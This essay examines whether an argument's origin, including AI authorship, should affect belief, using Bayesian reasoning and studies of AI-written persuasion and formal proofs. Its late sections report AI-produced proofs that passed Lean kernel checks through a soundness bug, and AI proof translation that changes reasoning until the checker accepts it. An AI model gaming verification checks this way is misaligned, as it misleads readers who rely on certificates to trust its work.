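# Should the Source of an Argument Change How Much Weight It Gets?

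## What it means to weigh an argument by its source

A reader can judge an argument by its reasoning, asking whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, or by its origin, asking who produced it and why. Logic textbooks mostly warn against relying on origin, yet juries, editors and doctors routinely consider where their information comes from and would do their jobs badly if they stopped. The question has become more pressing since large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write fluent arguments for almost any position at almost no cost.

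Suppose that someone reads this message about importing prescription drugs into the United States:

> A survey of forty common medicines found that Canadian pharmacies charge about half the American price. Canada inspects its drug factories as strictly as the United States does. Letting American pharmacies buy from Canada would therefore cut patients' bills without making their medicines less safe.

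The message and its survey are fictitious, but real messages of this kind do change minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, including drug importation. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

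Suppose the reader finds the drug message convincing and then learns that a language model wrote it. The reader might keep the new opinion because the words haven't changed, return partly or fully to the old one, or turn against drug imports altogether, taking a machine-written argument for a policy as evidence against it. The last reaction is nearly always a mistake. How far to return to the old opinion is harder to decide, and depends on which parts of the message the reader had taken on trust.

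### Argument and testimony

An argument offers premises in support of a conclusion, and a reader can in principle check it without trusting the author. Testimony is an assertion that someone offers for belief partly on their own word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates how much the speaker matters to testimony with two people who each report that your team won last night. One is a friend whom you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter, the other a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend, and much less clearly so in believing the stranger, although both make the same claim. (Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires, and so about whether a machine can give any. For now it is enough that readers often take a machine's word for things.)

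A text can be both argument and testimony, as the drug message is. Its sentence about the survey is testimony to anyone who does not have the survey. A reader could look up how Canada inspects drug factories, but few will. However, a reader can test the "therefore" just by thinking about it. A lower price at the Canadian pharmacy would mean a lower bill for the American patient only if importers pass the saving on and Canada has enough medicine to sell. The message has that gap regardless of who wrote it.

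Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to bad reasoning, makes the same distinction. The origin of a premise can be relevant to whether to believe it, especially when the premise is a historical claim, but the origin of the reasoning from premises to conclusion doesn't affect how strong that reasoning is.

### What "a machine wrote it" leaves out

An argument's provenance is the facts about its origin. Four of these matter: the producer, the selection (how this argument reached the reader rather than another), the aim, and the accountability (who answers for the argument if it is wrong). Knowing that a machine wrote an argument identifies only the producer.

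The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues illustrates how much that omits. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing at all. The text was identical in every case. No label mentioned that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement to persuade readers to support the policy, or that they had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. The instruction to persuade is a reason for caution, since the model would have argued for the policy whether or not it was a good one, but the corrections are a reason to trust the factual premises more than those of unedited machine text. A participant who knew only that an AI was the author could use neither fact and had to rely on a rough impression of machine text in general.

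Accountability can also vary while the producer stays the same. In February 2026, Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, ended a case because a lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly misused AI in drafting court filings, according to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). When asked to correct his filings, Feldman kept responding with documents that contained fake citations. Lawyers can face consequences for errors in filings they sign, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes, though evidently not enough of one for Feldman. Still, knowing that a named professional stands to lose from a false citation gives a reader some reason to trust the text that would be missing if it appeared in an anonymous post.

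### Three questions about a source

People who say they "don't trust" an argument from a machine may be judging whether to read it, how good its reasoning is, or how much it should change their belief in its conclusion.

Someone with an hour to read and forty articles to choose from can sensibly skip those from sources with a poor record. But skipping an article to save time gives them no reason to think its conclusion is wrong.

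Once the person has read the article, its origin is no help in deciding whether the steps follow from one another. Origin matters most to the question of how far to move one's belief, because belief in the conclusion depends on the premises too, and on whatever the author left out. (If the reader can check everything, origin may drop out of this question as well. Philosophers then say that the content screens off the source, meaning that once the content is known the source adds nothing.)

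A reader's opinion of the author is also a separate matter, though easy to confuse with these. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read short texts, including a campaign speech and a persuasive comment on a news article, and rate their fictitious authors. They then told each participant that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of the text, and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o had in fact written all of it, apart from minor human corrections. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, and they fell most for social and interpersonal writing. Participants commented on a loss of sincerity and effort. Those are good reasons to think less of an apology, but they have little to do with whether importing drugs would lower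 bills. Someone can think less of a politician for not writing the speech and still find its case for the policy as strong as before.

### How far to move

Probability theory makes the question about belief exact. Write $h$ for the claim and $e$ for the evidence, which in this case is the fact that the source sent this message. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

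The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

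Suppose the reader initially gives a 50% probability to the claim that imports would cut bills without reducing safety, and at first assumes the message comes from a careful source. The reader thinks a careful source would send such a message with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the reader's probability for the claim rises to 80%.

Now the reader learns that a language model wrote the message. Someone may have asked the model whether imports are a good idea, and it may have worked out the answer carefully. Or someone may have told it to argue for imports, in which case it would have sent the message whether or not the claim was true. The reader gives the first possibility a 60% chance and the second 40%. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows how to combine such possibilities by averaging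 the chance of the message across them, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false. This method assumes that the source's reliability does not depend on whether the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance of the message is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. If it is false, the chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.7, and the reader should be 63% confident that the claim is true.

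| The reader's view of the source | Chance of the message if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly careful | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% careful, 40% indifferent | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Certainly indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Informed, and usually says the opposite of the truth | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% |

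To discount an argument is to let it change one's belief less than it would if its source were different or unknown. In the table, the discount moves the likelihood ratio from 4 towards 1. A reader who started at 50% and had already gone up to 80% should come down to 63% on learning about the model. This drop only reverses part of the earlier rise, so even a source the reader considers worthless should not bring belief below 50%.

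To go below 50%, the reader would need a ratio under 1, meaning the source is more likely to send the message when the claim is false than when it is true. Hahn and colleagues give the example of someone we believe to be a liar, whose statements make the opposite more likely. This condition is hard to meet, because such a liar has to know the truth to avoid it so regularly. A model told to argue for imports can do so whether or not imports are a good idea.

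An unreliable source also limits how much any message can raise belief. Suppose a careful source always sends the message if the claim is true and never if it is false. With the same 40% chance of an indifferent source, the ratio is only 1 to 0.4, or 2.5, and belief stops at 71%. Only better information about the source can raise it further, however strong the content. Bayes' rule does not supply the 60% and 40%, and estimating them is most of the difficulty in judging machine-written arguments.

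People's intuitions seem to roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced a listener should be by short arguments. One was that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students gave higher ratings when the evidence was stronger or the source was better, and especially high ratings when both were true.

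### When origin is irrelevant

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The best-known variety is the ad hominem argument, which brings up something bad about the arguer or their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three forms of it. The abusive form attacks the person, as when someone dismisses Thompson's plan for the wetlands because police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. The circumstantial form points to self-interest, as when people reject industrialists' studies of pollution at their own factories. In the *tu quoque* ("you too") form, the objection is that speakers ignore their own advice, as when a neighbour recommends exercise but does none.

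Someone who cannot inspect the measurements may reasonably give the industrialists' studies less weight than an independent laboratory's, because the companies have an interest in the results. But it is a fallacy to conclude from that interest alone that their factories break the law, because this treats a ratio near 1 as if it were well below 1.

The stock example of a truly irrelevant origin is the daydream of August Kekulé, the German chemist who in 1865 proposed that the carbon atoms of benzene form a closed chain. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé recalled dozing by the fire and watching rows of atoms twist like snakes until one seized its own tail. Rocke (2015), in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the daydream to early 1862, if it happened. Chemists then thought that benzene came in two forms and had a close relative with only five carbon atoms, supposed facts that would have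 ruled out the ring hypothesis.

By 1864 other chemists had shown that the supposed facts were errors, and a pattern was emerging. Replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms gave a single compound, while replacing two gave three different compounds. A symmetrical ring of six carbons explains this. All six positions are alike, so it makes no difference where one replacement goes, but two replacements can sit side by side, with one position between them, or opposite each other. The evidence had changed since 1862, though the daydream was no better a source than before.

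Philosophers of science, following Hans Reichenbach, call the two matters the context of discovery and the context of justification. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, an article in *Informal Logic*, cites a critic who finds the distinction ambiguous. Kekulé seems to have accepted it. Hafner (1979), in *August Kekulé*, quotes his 1890 warning against publishing dreams before the waking intellect has examined them. Some scholars now suspect that Kekulé made up the story of his own dream, and Rocke is inclined to believe him, but the structure of benzene doesn't depend on whether he had it.

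By contrast, if a known liar says without evidence that Canadian pills cost half as much, we can judge the claim only by the liar's record, and doing so is not a fallacy. If the liar also provides the price list and the pharmacy's telephone number, the record matters much less.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an idea's origin is irrelevant when the evidence is clear-cut enough, but that people need to consider it otherwise. Origin can also add weight. People who could not evaluate the possible continuations of a chess game still had good reason to trust a move from the computer Deep Blue, because they understood how its program searched through them. Yudkowsky passes on Hal Finney's suggestion to call a correct appeal to origins the "genetic heuristic".

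Fallacy Files holds that facts about a person may be relevant to testimony but are irrelevant to an argument. Hahn and colleagues hold that an argument for a medical treatment should count differently when it comes from a doctor than when it comes from an anonymous blog. These positions are closer than they look, because most of the doctor's advantage lies in premises the patient cannot check, and those premises are testimony. The remaining disagreement is about how much of an everyday argument readers actually check, which is a question of fact. They may check all of a geometry proof. In the drug message, most readers have only the author's word for both premises, so learning that a model wrote it can be a sound reason to ask for the survey before going any further, but it doesn't weaken the step from pharmacy prices to patients' bills.

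## When a reader can check the whole argument

The case for ignoring an argument's source is strongest when the reader can check everything in the argument. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, makes that case with four imaginary speakers and a listener, Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur gives Barry's statement a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics and explain it as well as they can. David's explanation is detailed and has references, while Ernie's needs several leaps of faith, so Arthur gives David's statement 90% and Ernie's 10%.

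The difference between authority and argument appears when Arthur asks each pair for what they left out. Barry and Charles produce equally good technical cases, and their references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky concludes that David keeps a great advantage over Ernie, while Barry now has at best a minor one over Charles. People still want to hear the argument when they know how expert the speaker is, but they have little left to learn from that expertise once they fully know the argument.

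### From the sprinkler to the expert

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that number, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler:

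Night → Sprinkler → Slippery pavement

The graph for experts has the same shape:

Truth → Quality of the argument → Expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts tend to find and accept those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and so that the claim is true, but a reader who already has the argument doesn't need this evidence.

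For example, suppose the reader initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. A good argument for the claim exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The expert believes the claim with probability 0.9 if there is a good argument and 0.3 if there isn't.

A reader who knows only that the expert believes the claim must allow for both possibilities about the argument. If the claim is true, the chance that the expert believes it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If it is false, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The likelihood ratio is about 2.2, which raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 68%.

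Seeing the good argument is worth more. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 0.1, or 8, and belief rises to 89%. Write $T$ for the claim being true, $G$ for the good argument and $E$ for the expert's belief. Adding the expert's belief to the calculation gives

$$P(T \mid G, E) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.89$$

The 0.9 appears in every term and cancels. If the expert rejects the claim, 0.1 takes its place and cancels too.

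| What the reader knows | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The expert believes it | 68% |
| The expert rejects it | 26% |
| There is a good argument, whatever the expert thinks | 89% |
| There is no good argument, whatever the expert thinks | 18% |

After listening to Ernie, Arthur is in the situation described in the bottom row. Finding one bad argument for a claim would not normally put someone in that situation, because a better argument might exist, so Yudkowsky has Ernie insist that nobody could get a better explanation out of him.

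### What the cancellation needs

The expert's opinion cancels only if the reader can follow every step, the argument is complete, and no relevant counter-evidence is missing.

A reader who can't follow the steps has observed only that the argument looks good. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to such a reader, whose belief in them depends heavily on who is making them. Most readers of most arguments are somewhere between this reader and Arthur, and can check some steps but not others. Even a reader who understands every word may be unable to judge a step that relies on experience, such as how strongly a pattern in a rock face suggests an old river bed. Yudkowsky accepts that some of these judgements take the same thirty years of practice as the expert's.

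Giving the reader a complete argument is harder than it sounds, because the middle of the graph stands for all the reasons that convinced the expert, and the reader has only the ones the expert wrote down. A surgeon who advises against an operation may cite two studies but also rely on experience with several hundred patients. A reader who finds that the studies are weak has then learned little about whether the advice is good.

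Missing counter-evidence does the most damage. Good authorities are more likely to know about it, as Yudkowsky points out, and hearing the evidence that they did use doesn't reveal what a lesser authority would have missed. Suppose that in the example above the expert knows the rest of the field as well as the argument. Given the good argument, the expert now believes the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true but only 0.6 if it is false, because false claims often have a known problem. The expert's agreement then raises the reader from 89% to 93%, and the expert's dissent lowers the reader to 50%, cancelling everything the argument had achieved. There is now a second path from the truth to the expert's belief, which bypasses the argument. (Someone who chose the argument in order to persuade has a motive to hide the counter-evidence too.)

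Yudkowsky concedes that reliance on authority never quite vanishes. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, made the same statement about Bayesian probability, he would give slightly more probability to Jaynes's. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". Giving the expert only slightly more weight seems right for algebra but is probably too little for a medical or economic claim, where an expert who has read the same argument and still disagrees may well know something the reader doesn't.

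### Could authority screen off argument instead?

A sceptic might object that drawing the graph this way assumes the conclusion. Someone could just as easily draw it as Truth → Expert belief → Quality of the argument, and infer that once we know what the experts believe, their arguments give us no further evidence about the truth.

But the new graph implies a different factual claim, that among the claims an expert believes, the false ones have good arguments as often as the true ones. This is false in the worked example, where a good argument exists for 92% of the true claims the expert believes but only 25% of the false ones. A reader who already knows the expert's opinion should therefore still raise their confidence in the claim from 68% to 89% on finding a good argument, or lower it to 18% on learning that none exists.

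Some real cases fit the redrawn graph. For example, an engineer might decide whether a bridge is safe, and a press officer who knows no engineering might then write the best case for that decision. How convincing the press release is depends on the officer's talent, so a reader learns nothing about the bridge from it beyond the engineer's opinion. When a user tells a language model to defend the user's own view, the model may be in much the same position as the press officer.

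This works only if a "good" argument means a well-written one. If the press release includes the load calculations and the reader can check them against the bridge, whether they are correct depends on the bridge, so the graph again has an arrow from the truth to the argument. The right graph therefore depends partly on how the argument came about and partly on what the reader can check.

### A counterexample that fits in a post

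Mathematics comes closest to meeting all of Yudkowsky's conditions, and AI systems have recently provided good test cases. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He thanked a friend for asking about it, and also thanked "my other close friend fable", meaning Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture had existed in its current form since 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

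It concerns functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function is reversible, so that two different inputs never give the same output. Alpöge's post contained this function:

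$$F(x,y,z) = \big((1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

For the input (1, −1, 5), $xy$ is −1 and $1+xy$ is 0. The first entry of the output is 0, the second is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and the third is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The input (0, 2, −16) also gives (0, 2, 0), so the function is not reversible. Checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but needs only ordinary calculus. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the function disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

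A reader who has done these sums no longer needs to consider that a machine found the function or that its announcement read like a joke. New evidence can't overturn the result either, because those two inputs will always give the same output, whereas new facts about Canadian pharmacies could overturn the argument for importing drugs.

### A proof too long to check by hand

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is at the other extreme. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. The distance between two of its corners is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and its diameter is the largest such distance. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the dimension. For a cube, which has six facets, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, and the diameter is also 3. Francisco Santos found a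 counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%.

That left open a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension limits the diameter of every polytope. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under constraints such as budgets, is usually thought of as walking along the edges of a polytope. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI model's disproof, which constructs polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial.

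Nobody can check the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by plugging in numbers. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports the paper's length. The smallest polytope the paper constructs has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, a number that would take ten billion billion digits to write out. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts relays the dimension figure in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* She says she has not looked at the proof, but believes the result because it has a certificate from Lean.

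Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms. If the author leaves a gap, Lean lists it as an extra axiom, so a reader can ask for the list of axioms and see whether the proof is complete.

Unlike Arthur, who followed the arguments himself, Huiberts is relying on a program, but its result doesn't depend on trusting the author. Doubts about the source of the drug message limited how much it could raise belief. A certificate removes that limit, because a working checker won't accept a false theorem, even from an author with no regard for the truth.

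OpenAI's other mathematics shows how little a reader can learn about whether an argument is correct from knowing who produced it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the company's October release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning those without a Lean version. One unreleased model had produced all of the manuscripts, so knowing that an AI wrote them could not help a reader tell the sound papers from the flawed ones. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error later led to the retraction of three papers without any Lean code.

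### How far to trust the checker

An argument's source can still help a reader decide how strictly to check it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends a tool called comparator for any proof that might be malicious. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only the permitted axioms and, in its strictest mode, is accepted by several independently written kernels.

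The precaution is reasonable, because kernels have had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check, and that it also got past a week-old version of an independent kernel, nanoda, through an unrelated bug. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix within an hour.

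Lean has since gained four more kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and that proof, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to.

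AI wrote both the proof and the checker, but neither fact is much reason for doubt. De Moura says that any remaining bugs are most likely in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean therefore also ships a version written in another programming language, Rust, because that version is unlikely to have the same bugs.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean can verify that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false.

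That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version and the failure will make people look for the reason. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one in Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The doctored version covers even numbers from 6 up. It in effect subtracts the target number from the sum of the two primes and requires the result to be zero, in a kind of arithmetic where anything below zero counts as zero. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy it for 20, since 6 − 20 counts as 0, and for every larger target. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the doctored statement is true.

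In the Hirsch case, a reader would want to confirm that the formal definitions of polytope, facet and edge are the usual ones. A definition that missed some edges would make the routes between corners look longer than they are, and could produce a "disproof" of a conjecture that is actually true. The reader would also want to confirm that the result is that every polynomial fails for some polytope, since ruling out only the polynomials up to some fixed degree would not be enough. A specialist can look for such errors without reading the 57 pages.

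The reader should also check that the Lean code covers the main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Faisal reports that the certificate for the Hirsch paper covers both the disproof and the main bounds.

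Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes like the one in the Fermat example, since a list that left out a group would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker evidence against mistakes like the one in the Goldbach example.

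Even when the formal statement is correct and its Lean proof is valid, the proof in the written paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a paper's proof into Lean can change the reasoning until Lean accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, someone who only wants to know whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false can rely on the certificate, but someone who wants to learn from the paper why it is false still has to read the 57 pages and check their reasoning separately.

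## When a reader can check only part of it

If a reader can check only some of an argument's steps, the argument may look good and still be flawed. How likely that is depends partly on who wrote it.

### What passing a check is worth

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose that half of the arguments a reader meets are sound, and that after checking, sound arguments look good to the reader 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 arguments, 45 sound ones and 10 unsound ones will look good, so an argument that looks good has a 45/55, or about 82%, chance of being sound.

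Now suppose the author is skilled enough to make 60% of unsound arguments look good. There are still 45 sound arguments that look good, but now 30 unsound ones do too, so the probability that a good-looking argument is sound drops to 45/75, or 0.60. Passing the check is now weaker evidence that an argument is sound, even though the reader has been just as careful and the text may be word for word the same.

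In general, let $s$ be the share of the source's arguments that are sound, $p$ the chance that a sound one looks good to the reader, and $f$ the chance that an unsound one does. Then

$$\text{odds that a good-looking argument is sound} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{f}$$

The last fraction is a likelihood ratio, which falls from 4.5 to 1.5 when the author is skilled. It is rational to discount an argument because of its source only to the extent that fewer of that source's arguments are sound, or that more of its unsound ones pass the reader's check. If $f$ is zero, as it is for a working proof checker, the source makes no difference.

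Good writing also helps sound arguments pass, but most of them already do. If the skilled author also raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the probability only rises from 0.60 to 0.62. A stricter check that passes only 10% of this author's unsound arguments, and still passes 90% of the sound ones, brings the probability back to 0.90.

Unsound arguments can still have true conclusions. If half of them do, the reader should be 75% confident in a conclusion before examining the argument for it. If the argument then looks good, their confidence should rise to 91% with the ordinary author and 80% with the skilled one. The skilled author's argument is therefore still evidence for its conclusion, though weak.

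### Discounting premise by premise

A reader who has checked some parts of an argument shouldn't apply the same discount to all of it. The message about importing drugs has two factual premises, one about the price survey and one about factory inspections. Suppose a careful source gets each premise right with probability 0.9, a careless source does so with probability 0.7, and errors in the two premises are independent.

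| Premises the reader has confirmed | Chance both are true, careful source | Chance both are true, careless source |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The source makes a difference of 32 points when the reader has looked up neither premise, 20 points when the reader has looked up one, and none when the reader has looked up both.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish two ways a source's reliability matters. Sometimes the source's endorsement is the evidence, as when a specialist says that a treatment works. At other times the source only passes evidence on. A doctor should trust a test result less if the laboratory has mixed up samples before, even though the laboratory has no opinion about the patient. A language model can likewise misreport a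 real survey even when nobody has asked it to persuade, so a reader who has ruled out a bad motive still has a reason to look up the survey.

### Why content and source don't simply add

In *Bad logic, but good statistics*, Cook (2011) treats a guess based on who is making the argument as a reasonable starting probability (a prior), which data must then update.

*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) developed this reasoning into a theory in which a textbook fallacy can be a strong or weak argument, depending on its content. Hahn and colleagues then added the reliability of the source, which their model multiplies by the strength of the content. The same source can therefore matter a great deal for one message and not at all for another.

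The table below shows this for a reader who starts at 50%. It follows *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) in assuming that an unreliable source has a 50% chance of giving the argument, whether or not the claim is true.

| Likelihood ratio of the content, from a reliable source | Belief if the source is 99% likely to be reliable | Belief if it is 50% likely |
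|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless) | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% |
| 99 | 98.5% | 74.5% |

How high belief can rise also depends on the way in which a source is unreliable. A 40% chance of such a coin-flipping source keeps belief from rising above 80%. The limit was 71% for the indifferent source described earlier, which would have sent the message in any case.

Hahn and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they asked sixth-form students how convinced someone else should be. In a second experiment, they asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates about their own beliefs. The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they thought FIZZ, an invented energy drink, would raise their energy levels, then read one message in its favour and gave a second rating. The strongest message cited the drink's glucose content and laboratory tests on athletes. A weaker one quoted admiring sportspeople, and the weakest focused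 on the drink's bubbles and name. Each message came from either a circular email or a consumer watchdog.

The source made a significant difference only to the sportspeople message, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. This is an interaction, but it is a weak test of the theory, which allows the source to matter either more or less as the evidence gets stronger, depending on how convinced people already are. Each group also had only 20 students, so the study could easily have missed a difference for the strongest message. If there really was none, that is a little worrying, because a spammer can invent a statistic as easily as a celebrity quote, and the students had no way to check the laboratory tests.

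### Attacking the arguer

The same model explains why some personal attacks seem fair and others silly. Oaksford and Hahn compare two. In one, someone recommends investing in their own company, and someone else points out that the adviser is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes.

Suppose the listener is 50% confident that the investment is good, thinks the adviser is almost certainly reliable, and assumes that a reliable adviser never recommends a bad investment. The recommendation raises the listener's confidence to 99.5%, and learning that the adviser has only a 50% chance of being reliable lowers it to 75%. The patient is already 80% confident that stopping would be good for them. The doctor's advice raises this to 99.9%, and the same loss of reliability lowers it only to 92%. The objection to the doctor seems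 a weaker argument largely because the patient already thought the claim was likely before hearing the advice.

To test the model, Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 students 16 short dialogues. In one, a speaker has heard a man argue that Ford cars drive better and now strongly believes it. A companion replies that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". The students rated how convinced the speaker should be after the reply, and later rated how strongly the speaker had believed the claim before it. The average rating fell from 71% before the reply to 52% after it when the speaker had strongly believed the claim, and from 53% to 37% when the speaker had thought it merely possible.

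The model matched these averages closely when the source's reliability dropped from 99% to 50%. In the strong case, the best-fitting value for the speaker's belief before hearing the man was 38%. If so, the man's argument raised belief from 38% to 71%, and the attack removed a bit more than half of that rise, as a discount should. But nobody measured the 38%. Oaksford and Hahn report that the model accounts for 96% of the variation in eight averages, but they adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit those averages, so roughly half of that success comes from the fitting.

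A rival theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argument as a procedure for settling a disagreement and fallacies as breaches of its rules. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, describes the relevant rule, the freedom rule, under which people in a discussion may not prevent each other from putting forward or questioning a view. A personal attack breaks this rule when its purpose is to shut the other person out of the discussion. It can be legitimate when the other person has cited their own expertise, because that expertise is then part of the argument.

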